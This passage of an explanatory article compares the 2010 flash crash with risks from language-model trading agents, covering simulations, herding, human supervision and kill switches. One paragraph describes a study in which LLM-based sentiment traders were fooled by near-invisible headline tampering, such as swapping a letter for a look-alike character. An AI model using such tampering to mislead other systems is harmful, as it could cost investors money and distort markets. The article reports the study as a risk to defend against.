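Pham and colleagues used a language model only to set up their simulations. They gave it data from real Bitcoin crashes and had it estimate how four kinds of trader would behave, including how much volatility a market maker would tolerate before withdrawing. They then used these estimates to run 500 simulations with 100 traders each. Crashes occurred in 17.6 percent of the runs, compared with 0.8 percent when the traders' settings came from broad random ranges.

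The gap doesn't mean that language models cause crashes, because the simulator was meant to be realistic and the language model had been shown crash data. Pham and colleagues also estimated that lowering their measure of leverage would cut the crash rate to 13.6 percent. But they calculated that measure from the price's speed and acceleration, not from actual borrowing, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effect of limits on borrowing.

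There is still no direct comparison between language-model agents and the kind of rule-following programs that traded in 2010. Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, aims to provide one. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The partners plan to compare them with rule-based agents, look for what makes them act alike and test ways of changing their behavior. The project was still under way in June 2026.

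### How close is the comparison with 2010?

The parts of the 2010 crash that involved people carry over best. Firms would still set limits on losses and holdings in advance, and an agent would stop as soon as it hit one. Someone would then have to work out whether the prices were real and whether to restart the agent. Breeden doubts that a person can approve every action an agent takes. If an agent makes one decision a second and a person needs two minutes to check it, a firm would need 120 people to supervise one agent.

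The programs are less alike. The mutual fund's program in 2010 sold 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, and anyone who read that rule could have seen that it didn't depend on price. An agent told to sell 75,000 contracts without moving the market much might have stopped after a 3 percent fall, as a human broker probably would have. It would handle events its owner hadn't thought of better, but its owner would know less beforehand about what it would do. The economist Brunnermeier calls this problem "asymmetric understanding" and thinks AI traders could make the market's reactions more erratic than earlier algorithms did.

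A trained Q-learning agent only has to look up a score, so it could trade about as fast as the programs of 2010. A language model usually takes seconds to produce an answer, so it could have made only a handful of decisions during the E-mini's final plunge and would lose races to snipe stale quotes. Being slow doesn't by itself prevent a crash, because traders who react strongly to old prices can overshoot.

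*Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian's 2026 Sintra speech, suggests that language models may speed up how firms develop trading strategies. Firms can write code and test it on past data faster, and can launch and withdraw strategies sooner. In 2010 the programs reacted within milliseconds, but a firm's staff usually had time to get to know them. If a firm replaces its strategies every few days, its staff may be dealing with an unfamiliar program when something goes wrong. Knight Capital's staff needed 45 minutes to stop faulty trading by code their own firm had written.

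### Could better-informed agents steady prices?

On 6 May 2010, people seem to have needed between two and 15 minutes to check whether bad news lay behind the fall. An agent that reads news and company filings could do some of that checking in seconds. Adrian notes that firms already use AI to read earnings calls and economic news as they come out. Faster checking is the best reason to think that agents could make crashes milder, because it would shorten the correction time rather than the reaction time.

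The firms that passed up Procter & Gamble at a 23 percent discount lacked both a quick way to check its value and anyone allowed to risk money on it during the fall. Agents could estimate what a company is worth, but their owners would have to let them buy, and few owners are likely to let a program keep buying while it is losing money.

Agents could also be wrong together. A test at the University of Liechtenstein used ten trading models that relied on language models to judge the mood of company news. According to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, all ten made money over 14 months, but all were fooled by barely noticeable changes to headlines, such as swapping a letter for a near-identical character. In the worst case, tampering with the news about one stock on one day cut a model's total return by about 18 percentage points. In 2013 a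 false report of explosions at the White House pushed share prices down until people denied it. An altered headline that only machines misread might take longer to correct, because people would see nothing wrong with it.

Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University studied almost a million fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more, the Straits Times reports. So far, the evidence points away from Adrian's suggestion that well-governed AI could make investors' decisions more varied. But the spread of AI and the growing similarity of portfolios could share another cause, such as the growing weight of a few large technology companies in every portfolio. The study also looked at holdings rather than reactions within a minute, though funds that own the same shares are likely to want to sell them at the same time.

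Variety among agents doesn't always steady a market either. In the ECB experiment, the language-model agents disagreed most about what the others would do when the fund was neither strong nor weak, and the result was harder to predict. Disagreement helps in a falling market if some agents think the price is too low and have the money to buy, but not if they disagree only about when to stop trading, as in 2010, when firms stopped at different times.

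### Who could switch them off?

Breeden asked whether markets need an equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches for AI, so that all trading could be restricted or halted if faulty models set off a crash. She raised this as a question to explore in simulations, not as a proposal. Price moves trigger a circuit breaker regardless of who is trading, while a kill switch normally stops a particular trader or program.

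A kill switch that depends on finding a faulty AI agent would probably act too late, since the US agencies took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash. A price limit works without anyone knowing the cause, and the existing halts on US exchanges would stop AI agents along with everyone else. A kill switch would be most useful inside a firm, where it could stop a faulty agent before the price had moved far enough to halt the market.

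Stopping only the agents across a whole market could make a fall worse. Suppose they account for half the selling in a share but 80 percent of the bids. Switching them off halves the selling but leaves a fifth of the bids, so each remaining bid has to absorb two and a half times as much selling. Regulators would need to know whether the agents made up more of the selling or more of the bids, and that can change within seconds.

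Danielsson (2024) argues that AI makes crises faster and more severe, so the authorities should build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms and set up automatic crisis facilities. This would address the mismatch in speed between the authorities and the firms. But it would require trusting a program to distinguish panic from bad news, which market makers couldn't do in 2010, and firms might take more risk if they knew help would come automatically.

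Halts work least well in markets without a single exchange, because nobody there can stop all trading at once the way the CME did with the E-mini. Adrian warned at Sintra that AI could bring fast automated trading to less liquid assets that dealers trade privately, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective.

Agents that shop on people's behalf may be even harder to stop. Aldridge writes that agents now have shared technical standards for identifying themselves and making payments, but none for deciding who gets a scarce good. She also argues that a market's rules matter even more when its traders are software with opaque aims. Breeden said in June 2026 that consumers still mostly used agents for recommendations and made the purchase themselves, although companies were working to automate that step. The exchanges canceled the most extreme trades on the evening of the 2010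 crash, but Breeden said regulators and industry had yet to work out who should settle disputes and bear the cost of mistaken transactions when agents buy from each other.
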